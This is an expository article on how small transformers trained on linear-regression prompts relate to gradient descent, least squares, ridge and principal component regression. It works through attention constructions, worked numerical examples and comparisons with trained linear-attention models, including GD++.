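# Linear regression and principal component regression inside transformers: what the toy task shows about learned algorithms

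## The regression task, the models and the candidate algorithms

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to improve its predictions from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It became widely known through large language models. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from translation. When a prompt pairs the French words *maison* and *chat* with their English translations and ends with *chien*, a language model supplies "dog". In the tests of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, researchers put as many such demonstrations into the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). That paper's definition, quoted in The Gradient's review *In-Context Learning, In Context*, places the learning in an "inner loop" within the forward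 pass, the single run of the network that turns a prompt into an output.

The definition does not specify what the loop computes. Since 2022, researchers have studied this question using linear regression, a much simpler problem than language. They train small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on prompts that each contain a new regression problem, and then try to work out which statistical procedure the trained network runs. The main candidates are gradient descent, least squares, ridge regression and principal component regression.

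Gradient descent is involved at two levels that are easy to confuse. Researchers use it, or a close relative, to train the network's weights over a very large number of prompts. The hypothesis is that the trained network, with its weights now frozen, also performs steps of gradient descent on the few examples in a single prompt. Those steps would adjust a short list of regression coefficients, which exist only as numbers passed between the network's layers.

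### The task

Garg and colleagues introduced the task in 2022 because nobody knew how much a language model learns something new from its prompt and how much it only retrieves a task already familiar from training. Linear regression suits this question because the right answers are known. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that least squares recovers the hidden coefficients from enough noiseless examples, ridge regression gives the best estimate under Gaussian noise, and gradient descent approaches the answer in steps. Researchers can therefore test precisely which of these algorithms a network imitates.

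In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) draw a task vector $w$ of $D$ hidden coefficients from a standard normal distribution for each prompt. They also draw $N$ context inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a query input $x_q$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$. The eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ are directions in the input space, and its eigenvalues are the variances of the inputs along those directions. Every output in a prompt is computed from the same $w$, as $y_n = w^\top x_n$, without noise. Each prompt has a new $w$, so memorising any particular set of coefficients does not help the network.

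The network receives the prompt as a matrix:

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each column is one token, the unit on which a transformer operates. The zero takes the place of the query's $y$, which the network has to predict. If $\hat y_q$ is the network's prediction, training lowers the average squared error on the query, $(y_q - \hat y_q)^2$. For scale, a network that always predicted zero would have an average squared error equal to the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$.

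The setup varies between papers. Garg and colleagues give each $x$ and each $y$ a separate token and train the network to predict every $y$ in the sequence from the examples before it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, put $x$ and $y$ in one token, draw the inputs from a uniform distribution and score only the last prediction. Many experiments set $\Lambda$ to the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. This simplifies the algebra but hides some of the differences between the candidate algorithms, because principal component regression then has no basis for choosing among directions. The basic design has lasted, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still uses a prompt matrix with the query's label masked and the same simplified attention as the early theoretical work.

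### Attention with and without softmax

A transformer layer moves information between tokens by attention. It multiplies each token by three trained matrices to produce three vectors, a key, a query and a value. In the picture that Zhao offers, a token's query vector is a request, the keys are addresses and the values are the stored contents. The layer scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query vector with the other token's key, and then adds to each token a sum of the values, weighted by the scores. (The word "query" has two uses here. Every token has a query vector, whereas "the query" on its own means the last input in the prompt, $x_q$.)

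Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax: it exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Linear attention leaves this step out and uses the raw scores. A layer with a single attention head, meaning a single set of the three matrices, then computes

$$X + \frac{1}{N}\, W^V X X^\top (W^K)^\top W^Q X$$

where $W^V$, $W^K$ and $W^Q$ are the value, key and query matrices. The prediction $\hat y_q$ is the bottom right entry of the result, the place where the prompt had its zero. Further heads each add a term of the same shape with matrices of their own.

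Most of the work happens in the product $XX^\top$, which sums products of entries over all the tokens. One block of it is $\sum_n y_n x_n$, and division by $N$ turns this into the context correlation,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n .$$

Zhang and colleagues start the blocks of weights that the task does not need at zero, where training then leaves them. With those gone, the prediction of a layer with $H$ heads shrinks to

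$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, \beta^\top U_i\, x_q$$

where $v_i$ is a single number from the value matrix of head $i$ and $U_i$ is a $D \times D$ block of the product of its key and query matrices.

Linear attention is a nonlinear function of the prompt, despite its name. Every term in the last formula multiplies a context output by an entry of a context input and an entry of the query, so the prediction is cubic in the numbers in the prompt. Doubling every number makes the prediction eight times as large. When the context is fixed, the prediction is linear in the query.

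Researchers use this layer because they can analyse it on paper. Von Oswald and colleagues changed standard attention only by removing the softmax. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) stacks several such layers and adds a mask so that the sums include only the context examples. A full transformer keeps the softmax and also has multi-layer perceptrons (small networks that transform each token separately) and normalisation steps that rescale the numbers between layers. Its output has no formula as short as the one for $\hat y_q$. A theorem about linear attention therefore applies to full transformers only by analogy until someone runs the corresponding experiment on them.

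### The candidate algorithms

Every candidate turns the context into a vector of estimated coefficients, $\hat w$, and predicts $\hat w^\top x_q$. A prompt with two examples in two dimensions is enough to run all of them by hand. Let the context be $x = (1,0)$ with $y = 2$ and $x = (0,2)$ with $y = 2$, and let the query be $(1,1)$:

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

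The context correlation is $\beta = \tfrac12\,[\,2(1,0) + 2(0,2)\,] = (1,2)$. The algorithms also use the covariance of the inputs in this context, $\hat\Lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_n x_n^\top$. It has 0.5 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the inputs' variance is four times as large along the second coordinate as along the first.

Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the context examples. When $\hat\Lambda$ has an inverse, the solution is $\hat w = \hat\Lambda^{-1}\beta$. In the example this gives $(2,1)$, which fits both pairs exactly, and the prediction is 3. When the context has fewer examples than dimensions, $\hat\Lambda$ has no inverse and many coefficient vectors fit the examples exactly. The usual convention is to choose the shortest of these vectors.

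Ridge regression penalises large coefficients by minimising the total squared error plus $r\lVert w \rVert^2$, where $r$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is $\hat w = (\hat\Lambda + \tfrac{r}{N} I)^{-1}\beta$. Setting $r = 1$ gives coefficients $(1, 0.8)$ and a prediction of 1.8. The penalty only makes predictions worse on noiseless data such as these, but it can improve them when outputs are noisy. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) states that if the hidden coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then ridge regression with $r = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor. As the noise variance approaches zero, this predictor approaches least squares.

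Gradient descent reaches its coefficients by steps. With the halved mean squared error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (w^\top x_n - y_n)^2$$

the gradient is $\hat\Lambda w - \beta$. At $w = 0$ the gradient is just $-\beta$, so one step of size $\eta$ from zero lands on $\eta\beta$. A step of size 0.5 gives $(0.5, 1)$ and a prediction of 1.5. Further steps approach least squares, though at uneven speed. The second coordinate has already arrived at its final value of 1, while the first goes through 0.5, 0.875 and about 1.16 on its way to 2, because the inputs vary little in that direction and the gradient there is weak. A bigger step is no cure. At size 1, the second coordinate jumps back and forth between 2 and 0 for ever.

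Preconditioned gradient descent corrects for the uneven speeds by multiplying the gradient by a matrix $A$ that rescales the directions. Ahn and colleagues write the update as $w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w)$, so one step from zero gives $w = A\beta$. With $A = \hat\Lambda^{-1}$, that step gives exactly the least-squares solution. A network might compute the covariance from the prompt or use one stored in its weights during training, and the two can lead to different predictions. Suppose the training inputs had variances 1 and 2 along the two coordinates and the network stored the inverse of that covariance. Its step would give $(1,1)$ and a prediction of 2, whereas a network that computed the covariance from this prompt would predict 3. The two nearly agree over a long context drawn from the training distribution, since $\hat\Lambda$ approaches $\Lambda$ as examples accumulate.

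Principal component regression uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most. It finds the eigenvectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ of the covariance, in descending order of their variances $s_1, s_2, \dots$, keeps the top $m$ of them and does least squares within those:

$$\hat w = \sum_{d=1}^{m} \frac{e_d^\top \beta}{s_d}\, e_d$$

In the example, the top principal component is the second coordinate. Regression on it alone gives $(0,1)$ and predicts 1, while regression on both components is the same as least squares. Textbook principal component regression computes the components from the given data, but the version that Zhang and colleagues derive for linear attention takes the directions and variances from the stored $\Lambda$.

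Written this way, every algorithm takes the least squares coefficient along each principal direction of the context and multiplies it by some factor.

| Algorithm | Factor, first coordinate (variance 0.5) | Factor, second coordinate (variance 2) | Coefficients | Prediction at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | (1, 0.8) | 1.8 |
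| One gradient step, size 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| One gradient step, size 1 | 0.5 | 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| One preconditioned step, stored variances 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Regression on the top component | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

All of these predictions also have the form $\beta^\top M x_q$ for some matrix $M$. A linear attention layer's prediction has the same form, but its matrix is fixed once training ends. A single layer can therefore implement a plain gradient step, for which von Oswald and colleagues wrote down suitable weights, or a preconditioned step with stored covariance. It cannot implement exact least squares, whose matrix changes with the prompt. The doubling test leads to the same conclusion, because when every number in the prompt doubles, the least squares prediction doubles while the layer's prediction grows eightfold. *In-context learning of solution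 to simple linear regression task* (2026) attributes the difficulty to division. Least squares needs division to compute a matrix inverse, whereas gradient descent uses repeated multiplication and addition instead.

### Expressing, matching and carrying out an algorithm

Because the candidates can give different answers on the same prompt, one can tell them apart by feeding prompts to a trained network and comparing its outputs with theirs. However, two candidates with different coefficients can agree on a single query. On the query $(1,1)$, a gradient step of size 1 and least squares both predict 3, although their coefficients are $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ respectively. On the query $(1,0)$, they predict 1 and 2 respectively. Akyürek and colleagues guard against such coincidences with two measures. The first is the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs. For the second, they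 hold the context fixed, collect each predictor's answers to many new queries, fit a linear function to those answers and compare the coefficients.

Easy prompts can also hide the differences between algorithms. If the two examples in the context appeared a hundred times each, ridge regression with penalty 1 would predict 2.98, so close to the least-squares prediction of 3 that a slightly inexact network could be mistaken for either algorithm. The differences are clearer when prompts are short or noisy, or when their inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Akyürek and colleagues therefore test on problems where the examples don't fully determine the answer and reasonable procedures disagree.

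People make three claims about a network and an algorithm, and even a careful comparison of outputs supports only one of them. The weakest claim is that a transformer can *express* the algorithm, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it. To prove this, it is enough to write down such weights and check the algebra, but that doesn't show that training finds them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) raise this objection to some of the early literature in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They argue that the existence of suitable weights for one well-defined task is a fact about the architecture, and lends little support to the much broader claim that language models trained on ordinary text learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Theorems about which weights minimise the training error provide some of the missing evidence about trained networks.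 They identify the weights that training should reach if it succeeds, but a separate argument or experiment has to show that it reaches them.

A trained model *matches* an algorithm when its outputs agree with the algorithm's. Von Oswald and colleagues use italics in their headings to distinguish expressing an algorithm from matching it, writing that linear self-attention *can* emulate gradient descent and that trained transformers *do* mimic it. The evidence for a match is a comparison over many prompts, which supports the claim only for the range of prompts tested. The measures depend on the task. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which studies classification, compares a trained attention layer with a gradient step on each context separately, using the loss, the probability assigned to the correct class, and the entropy of the prediction (how spread out it is).

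The strongest claim is that a trained model *carries out* the algorithm, meaning that its internal steps are the algorithm's steps. Matching outputs cannot establish this, because training constrains how a network maps inputs to outputs but generally leaves open how it computes that mapping. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) calls this problem underdetermination. A network could compute least squares by inverting a matrix directly, by updating an inverse one example at a time, or by taking a great many gradient steps, and the outputs would be practically the same. To tell these methods apart, researchers have to examine the weights or the hidden states, which are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, train small auxiliary models, called probes, to predict a quantity such as the least squares coefficients from the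 hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change the quantity inside the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

If a network carries out an algorithm, its outputs match the algorithm's, and if they match on every prompt, the architecture can express the same function. Refuting a weaker claim also refutes the stronger claims that imply it, so a clear mismatch in outputs is enough to reject the claim that a network carries out the algorithm exactly.

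The smallest models have a single layer of linear attention, and their formula shows every operation, so there is little left to discover about the internal steps, but it is unclear what to call the algorithm. One gradient step from zero produces $\eta\beta$, a rescaled average of the products $y_n x_n$. Garg and colleagues used the same average as a simple baseline, without mentioning gradient descent. Either description fits a network that computes $\eta\beta^\top x_q$. Gradient descent differs from the plain average only from the second step onwards, when it must subtract $\hat\Lambda w$, the part of the correlation that the current coefficients already explain. Evidence from several steps or layers therefore supports gradient descent more strongly than evidence from one.

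Transformers can express gradient descent on a regression problem, but according to *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is still unclear. The paper gives weights that output the least squares estimate for a simple regression problem. It also raises the possibility that a small trained transformer reaches that estimate with another kind of solver, since it may have too few layers for enough gradient steps.

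## Attention weights that carry out a regression step

To prove that a transformer can express gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues wrote down four small matrices for a single layer of linear attention. The algebra is short enough to check by hand.

### A gradient step as a change to the data

An attention layer has no regression coefficients to adjust. All it can do is add numbers to tokens, so the construction first turns a gradient step into a change to the data. Let the current coefficients be $w_0$. One step of size $\eta$ on the halved mean squared error changes them by

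$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(w_0^\top x_n - y_n)\,x_n .$$

After the step, the error on example $n$ is

$$(w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x_n - y_n \;=\; w_0^\top x_n - (y_n - \Delta w^\top x_n).$$

The right-hand side is the error of the old coefficients on a new target. Adding $\Delta w$ to the coefficients therefore has the same effect on every error as subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_n$ from each target. In the two-example prompt of the previous section, a step of size 0.5 from zero gives coefficients $(0.5, 1)$ and predictions of 0.5 and 2. The equivalent change to the data is to subtract these predictions from the targets, which lowers them from 2 and 2 to 1.5 and 0.

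### The four matrices

Each token is a column $e_n = (x_n, y_n)$. Besides the key, query and value matrices, this version of the layer has a projection matrix $P$, which multiplies the weighted sum of the values before the layer adds it to the token:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{n=1}^{N} (W_V e_n)\,(W_K e_n)^\top (W_Q e_j)$$

Proposition 1 of the paper uses

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

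The key and query matrices keep $x$ and delete $y$, so the score between two tokens is the dot product $x_n^\top x_j$. The value matrix computes each token's current error, $w_0^\top x_n - y_n$, and puts it in the $y$ slot. The layer multiplies each error by its score, adds up the products and scales the sum by $\eta/N$, which gives exactly $-\Delta w^\top x_j$. Every token keeps its $x$, and its $y$ becomes $y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j$.

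The query token goes through the same update. Its $y$ slot starts at $-w_0^\top x_q$, which is zero when $w_0 = 0$, and ends at $-(w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x_q$. This is the negative of the new prediction, so a final multiplication by $-1$ reads it out. A single layer could avoid this multiplication by using a value matrix with the opposite sign, but it would then add the change in prediction to each context example's target instead of subtracting it, and the next layer would start from the wrong errors.

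For the two-example prompt with $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$, $P$ multiplies by 0.25. The context tokens are $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,2,2)$, and each has the value $-2$. The query token $(1,1,0)$ has a score of 1 with the first and 2 with the second, so the weighted sum is $-2 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 2 = -6$. Multiplying by 0.25 gives $-1.5$, and changing the sign gives 1.5, the same prediction as one gradient step.

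A second layer with the same matrices takes a second step, because the $y$ slots now hold whatever the first step left unexplained:

| | $y$ slot of (1,0) | $y$ slot of (0,2) | $y$ slot of the query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| After layer 2 | 1.125 | 0 | −1.875 | 1.875 |
| After layer 3 | 0.844 | 0 | −2.156 | 2.156 |

These are the predictions of ordinary gradient descent on its slow way to 3. No token holds the coefficients at any point.

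The sum in the update runs over the context tokens only. This restriction makes no difference in the first layer when $w_0 = 0$, because the query's value is then zero, but it matters in later layers. If the second layer also counted the query token, which by then holds $-1.5$, the prediction would fall to 1.125 instead of rising to 1.875.

The matrices are not unique. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and doubling one product while halving the other does not change the output. Anyone who compares trained weights with these matrices has to correct for this first.

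Softmax attention can imitate the layer only roughly. For small scores, $e^s$ is close to $1 + s$, so softmax weights resemble the linear ones plus a constant, which von Oswald and colleagues suggest subtracting with a second head. Some error remains because softmax weights must sum to one. In the two-example prompt, for instance, both outputs are 2, so a softmax average of them is 2 whatever the query, and the two heads cancel completely. Softmax attention can imitate the layer more easily on long prompts. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) analyses a softmax layer on a long regression prompt by comparing it with a linear layer on an infinitely long one.

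### When x and y arrive as separate tokens

Proposition 1 assumes that each token already contains both $x$ and $y$. For prompts that put them in separate tokens, like those of Garg and colleagues, Proposition 3 adds a layer that pairs them. Each token includes a positional encoding, a vector that marks its place in the prompt. The key matrix reads out a token's position and the query matrix reads out the next position, so each token's attention score is highest for the token after it. The value matrix then copies that next token's $y$ into the slot that held the first token's position. For example, if the token for $(1,0)$ is followed by 2, it becomes $(1,0,2)$.

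The old $y$ tokens remain and would disturb the sums, so another head has to set them to zero. Copying also uses a layer, so a two-layer network that reads $x$ and $y$ separately can perform one such gradient step.

### Arithmetic inside a full transformer

Akyürek and colleagues work with a full transformer in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They show that a single layer can perform any one of four operations: copying numbers from an earlier token, applying a linear map, multiplying, and dividing. They then write regression algorithms as sequences of these operations.

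Multiplication exploits the curvature of GeLU, the smooth function that the perceptrons apply to each number. For small $a$ and $b$,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b)\big] \approx ab .$$

With $a = b = 0.1$, the left side is 0.0099 and the true product is 0.01. With $a = b = 1$, the left side is 0.34 and the true product is 1, so the network must shrink its numbers before multiplying and enlarge the result afterwards. The network divides using layer normalisation, which divides the entries of a token by their standard deviation. If one entry is a huge multiple of a positive number $c$ and another is the negative of that multiple, these two entries dominate the standard deviation, so layer normalisation divides the other entries by $c$, up to a known factor.

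A gradient step on one example takes nine operations. The token holding $y$ copies in the $x$ before it, the next layers compute the error and the new coefficients $w$, and the last layers move $w$ to the query token and multiply it by the query input. The hidden states do contain $w$ in this case, and their width needs to grow only in proportion to the dimension $D$.

For ridge regression the obstacle is the matrix inverse. The Sherman–Morrison formula avoids computing it in one go, by updating a known inverse when one example arrives:

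$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

The only division is by a single number. In the two-example prompt with penalty 1, the process starts from $A = I$. The first example changes the inverse to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 1, and the second changes the entries to 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying by $\sum_n y_n x_n = (2,4)$ gives $(1, 0.8)$, the ridge coefficients found earlier. The network must store the whole inverse, so its width grows with $D^2$.

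Both theorems cover a single update, and the operations are repeated for each example in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues present the results as upper bounds on the size that suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. The gradient-descent construction uses nine layers per example, so a prompt of 40 examples would require more than 300 layers. The best network in their experiments read prompts of that length with only 16 layers, so it does not follow the construction literally.

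### Ridge regression to a chosen precision

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a more efficient construction with explicit error bounds. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, two heads can recover the raw score that linear attention would use.

Their layer splits the computation differently from Proposition 1. Every token has a slot for the current coefficients. The score between two tokens supplies the error, $w^\top x_n - y_n$, and the value supplies $x_n$, so the layer adds the gradient step directly to the coefficient slot. On the two-example prompt, one layer changes that slot from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,1)$, and a second layer multiplies the coefficients by the query to give 1.5. In general, $L$ gradient steps take $L+1$ layers.

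Enough steps bring the coefficients as close to the ridge solution as one likes. To guarantee a prediction error of at most $\varepsilon$, the construction uses at most three heads per layer and

$$\Big\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B}{2\varepsilon}\Big\rceil + 1 \quad\text{layers, where}\quad \kappa = \frac{s_{\max} + r/N}{s_{\min} + r/N} .$$

Here $B$ bounds the product of the input size and the coefficient size, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ bound the variances of the context inputs along their principal directions. In the example, $s_{\max}$ is 2 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.5, so $\kappa$ is 4 for least squares and 2.5 for ridge regression with penalty 1. Each further decimal digit of precision takes about 18 layers for least squares and 12 for ridge regression. With fewer examples than dimensions, the smallest variance is zero, so the guarantee fails for least squares but still holds for ridge regression.

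The same paper constructs networks that choose between algorithms. One splits the context into a training part and a validation part, runs ridge regression on the first with several penalties in parallel, and measures the errors on the second. Three more layers then output a blend of the predictors whose validation errors are close to the lowest. When noise levels vary between prompts, such a network gets close to the lowest possible expected error without receiving the noise level as input. Another network first checks the example outputs in the prompt. If they are all 0 or 1, it runs logistic regression, a classification method, and otherwise it almost always runs least squares. So the algorithm a network runs may depend on the prompt.

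### Least squares in two layers

With one input variable and an intercept, least squares has a formula simple enough to compute outright. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the context, $V$ the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the outputs, the prediction at a query $u$ is

$$\hat y(u) = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x).$$

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* implements this in two layers of linear attention with two heads and four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second, one head computes $C$ times each centred input, the other computes $V$, and layer normalisation divides the first result by the second, as in the trick of Akyürek and colleagues. This version needs long prompts because the averages include the query token. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression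 task* removes this requirement by masking the query token. Both versions need some very large weights and others near zero, because the division is accurate only when two entries are much larger than the rest.

Both papers also trained networks of this size, ten times each, on prompts of 50 examples. The target was the least squares prediction itself, and a penalty on the absolute size of some weights pushed unneeded ones towards zero. If a trained network divides in the way the construction does, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation step should correlate positively with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs, both with the mask and without it. The most accurate run with the mask had a correlation of 0.97, but the most accurate run without it had a correlation of only 0.51, so some other solution is at least as accurate in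 that case.

The best masked run had a mean squared error of 0.000058 against least squares. Gradient descent on the slope alone, with the best of five step sizes, needed four steps to reach 0.000061. The unmasked paper's construction takes three layers to perform two gradient steps, so four steps in two layers seem infeasible. This is reasonable evidence against plain gradient descent in that run, though it relies on known constructions, not a proof that no shorter one exists. The correlation is also weaker evidence than an intervention would be, since nobody altered the division inside the network to see whether the prediction changed with it.

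### What a construction proves

A construction proves only that an architecture can express an algorithm, and the same architecture can usually express several. The ReLU transformers of Bai and colleagues can run ridge regression, logistic regression or Lasso (a variant of least squares that favours coefficients of exactly zero), depending on their weights. A single algorithm can also be implemented in very different ways. One construction of gradient descent doesn't store the coefficients $w$ in the tokens, while another writes them into every token, so a search of the hidden states for $w$ could miss the first.

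If a construction gives weights that predict almost as well as least squares, the weights with the lowest error must predict at least as well as the constructed ones. Bai and colleagues use this to bound the error of a network that minimises its training loss over a finite number of prompts. The bound assumes that training finds the minimum, and it does not establish how the network computes its predictions.

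Experiments have to determine whether training finds hand-built weights, and most of these constructions are too elaborate to compare directly with trained weights. Nearly all their entries are zero, which is also one of the objections to extending the argument to language models. Proposition 1 can be compared directly because, after the correction for scale, it predicts every entry of two small matrices, which can be checked against the weights of a trained linear attention layer.

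## Trained linear-attention models compared with gradient descent

After writing down weights that perform a gradient step, von Oswald and colleagues trained the same kind of layer from small random weights to see what it would learn. Each prompt had ten examples with noiseless outputs, and each input had ten coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Every training step used 2,048 new prompts, so no regression problem was repeated.

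For comparison, they built a second layer from the four matrices of Proposition 1. They chose its step size by line search, trying a range of values on 10,000 prompts and keeping the best. Both layers then predicted the outputs for the queries in another 10,000 prompts.

Least squares makes no error on this task, because ten noiseless examples determine the ten coefficients. A single gradient step, even at the best step size, still has about half the expected squared error of always predicting zero, so the two algorithms are easy to tell apart.

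### One layer against one step

The trained layer reached the same loss as the gradient step. Two procedures can have the same average error and still give different predictions on individual prompts, but here the distance between the two predictions on each prompt was also close to zero.

They next compared sensitivities, the derivatives of each prediction with respect to the query. A layer's sensitivity is the vector of coefficients it estimated from the context, so two layers with the same sensitivity agree on every possible query. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was almost 1, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. But cosine similarity ignores length. In the two-example prompt from the earlier sections, gradient steps of size 0.5 and 1 give coefficients $(0.5, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, whose cosine similarity is exactly 1 although one set of predictions is twice the other.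 (The least squares coefficients, $(2,1)$, have a similarity of 0.8 with both.) The researchers therefore also measured the distance between the vectors, which was small.

All these measures concern outputs, so the researchers also compared weights. They multiplied out $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$ and corrected for the scale that the construction leaves open. The trained products then visibly resembled the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets entry by entry gave a third layer with the same loss. This is a demanding test because two layers can compute the same function even when the average of their weights does not. For example, reversing the signs of both products leaves every output unchanged, but the average of the original and reversed weights is zero, so the averaged layer predicts zero for every prompt. The correction for scale removes this ambiguity, and the successful average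 makes it unlikely that the trained layer computes the same function in a different way.

Part of the match comes from initialization. Only the query's prediction enters the loss, and the query's $y$ slot starts at zero, so some entries of the two products, including all those that would change a token's $x$, cannot affect the loss of a single layer. Training leaves these entries near their small initial values, so they agree with the zeros in the construction.

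Those entries do matter when a layer runs again on its own output, so the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to run only once. With unscaled updates, both the trained layer and the gradient step soon diverged. A step size tuned for a single step is too large for repeated use because it overshoots in the directions where the inputs vary most. When the researchers multiplied both updates by 0.75, the two losses fell steadily and together for 50 repetitions.

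They also tried prompts unlike those used in training, with inputs from a wider or narrower range, larger or smaller task vectors, or inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The losses of the two layers stayed almost identical, even where both were high. With inputs from twice the original range, a gradient step of the original size has about five times the expected error of predicting zero. Changing the input range adds little to the comparison, though, because agreement at one scale guarantees agreement at every scale. Multiplying the inputs by $\alpha$ also multiplies the noiseless outputs by $\alpha$, so a single layer of linear attention multiplies its prediction by $\alpha^3$, whatever its weights.

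The trained layer matches gradient descent only if it is trained on enough different prompts. When the researchers reused a fixed set of 128 prompts instead of generating new ones, the layer did not align with gradient descent. With more than 2,048 prompts, the alignment was almost perfect.

### Deeper models and GD++

Trained models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, which is what stacked copies of the construction compute. A looped model, which applies one layer twice with the same weights, beat two steps of plain gradient descent, and five layers with separate weights beat five steps. Both models aligned well with plain gradient descent early in training but less well by the end, so it is the wrong description of the finished models.

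The researchers found a better description in a variant that they named GD++. Each layer still takes a gradient step on the $y$ slots, but it also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

Here the columns of $X$ are only the context inputs, and $\gamma$ is a single number. One attention head can make both changes at once. To do so, the value matrix must keep $x$ and compute the error. The projection matrix then multiplies the $x$ part by $-\gamma$ and the $y$ part by $\eta/N$.

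In the two-example prompt, $XX^\top$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the layer multiplies every first coordinate by 0.9 and every second coordinate by 0.6. The context inputs become $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 1.2)$, and the query becomes $(0.9, 0.6)$. The right answer is still 3 because the layer transforms the query and the examples in the same way, but the coefficients are now 2.22 and 1.67 instead of 2 and 1. The new $XX^\top$ has 0.81 and 1.44 on its diagonal, so the ratio between the two entries has fallen from 4 to 1.8.

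This speeds up the next gradient step because the second coordinate limits the step size less. The step size that suits the second coordinate exactly rises from 0.5 to 1.39, and the larger step helps the first coordinate. The prediction after two layers is 2.34, against 1.875 for two plain steps. After one layer it is 1.5 either way, because the inputs change too late to affect that prediction.

In general, the change turns an eigenvalue $s$ of $XX^\top$ into $s(1-\gamma s)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones as long as $\gamma$ is not too large. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that repeating it gives very fast convergence. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error, suitable settings of GD++ need a number of layers of order

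$$\log \kappa + \log\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} .$$

Their proof sets $\gamma$ in each layer to one third of the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue. If the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue starts at 4, successive layers reduce it to 2.12, 1.32, 1.05, 1.002 and 1.000002. Once the ratio is close to 1, each layer roughly squares its distance from 1, as Newton's method does, and a single gradient step nearly solves the problem. At a ratio of 4, the plain gradient steps in the construction of Bai and colleagues take about 18 layers for each further decimal digit of accuracy.

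The proof allows $\gamma$ to depend on the eigenvalues of the prompt, whereas a trained network must use the same $\gamma$ for every prompt. The gain is still large in practice. Vladymyrov and colleagues used noiseless prompts with 20 examples in ten dimensions to train models that could only run GD++. The error fell from 1.77 with one layer to 0.34 with two, 0.019 with three, 0.0001 with four and 0.0000001 with five.

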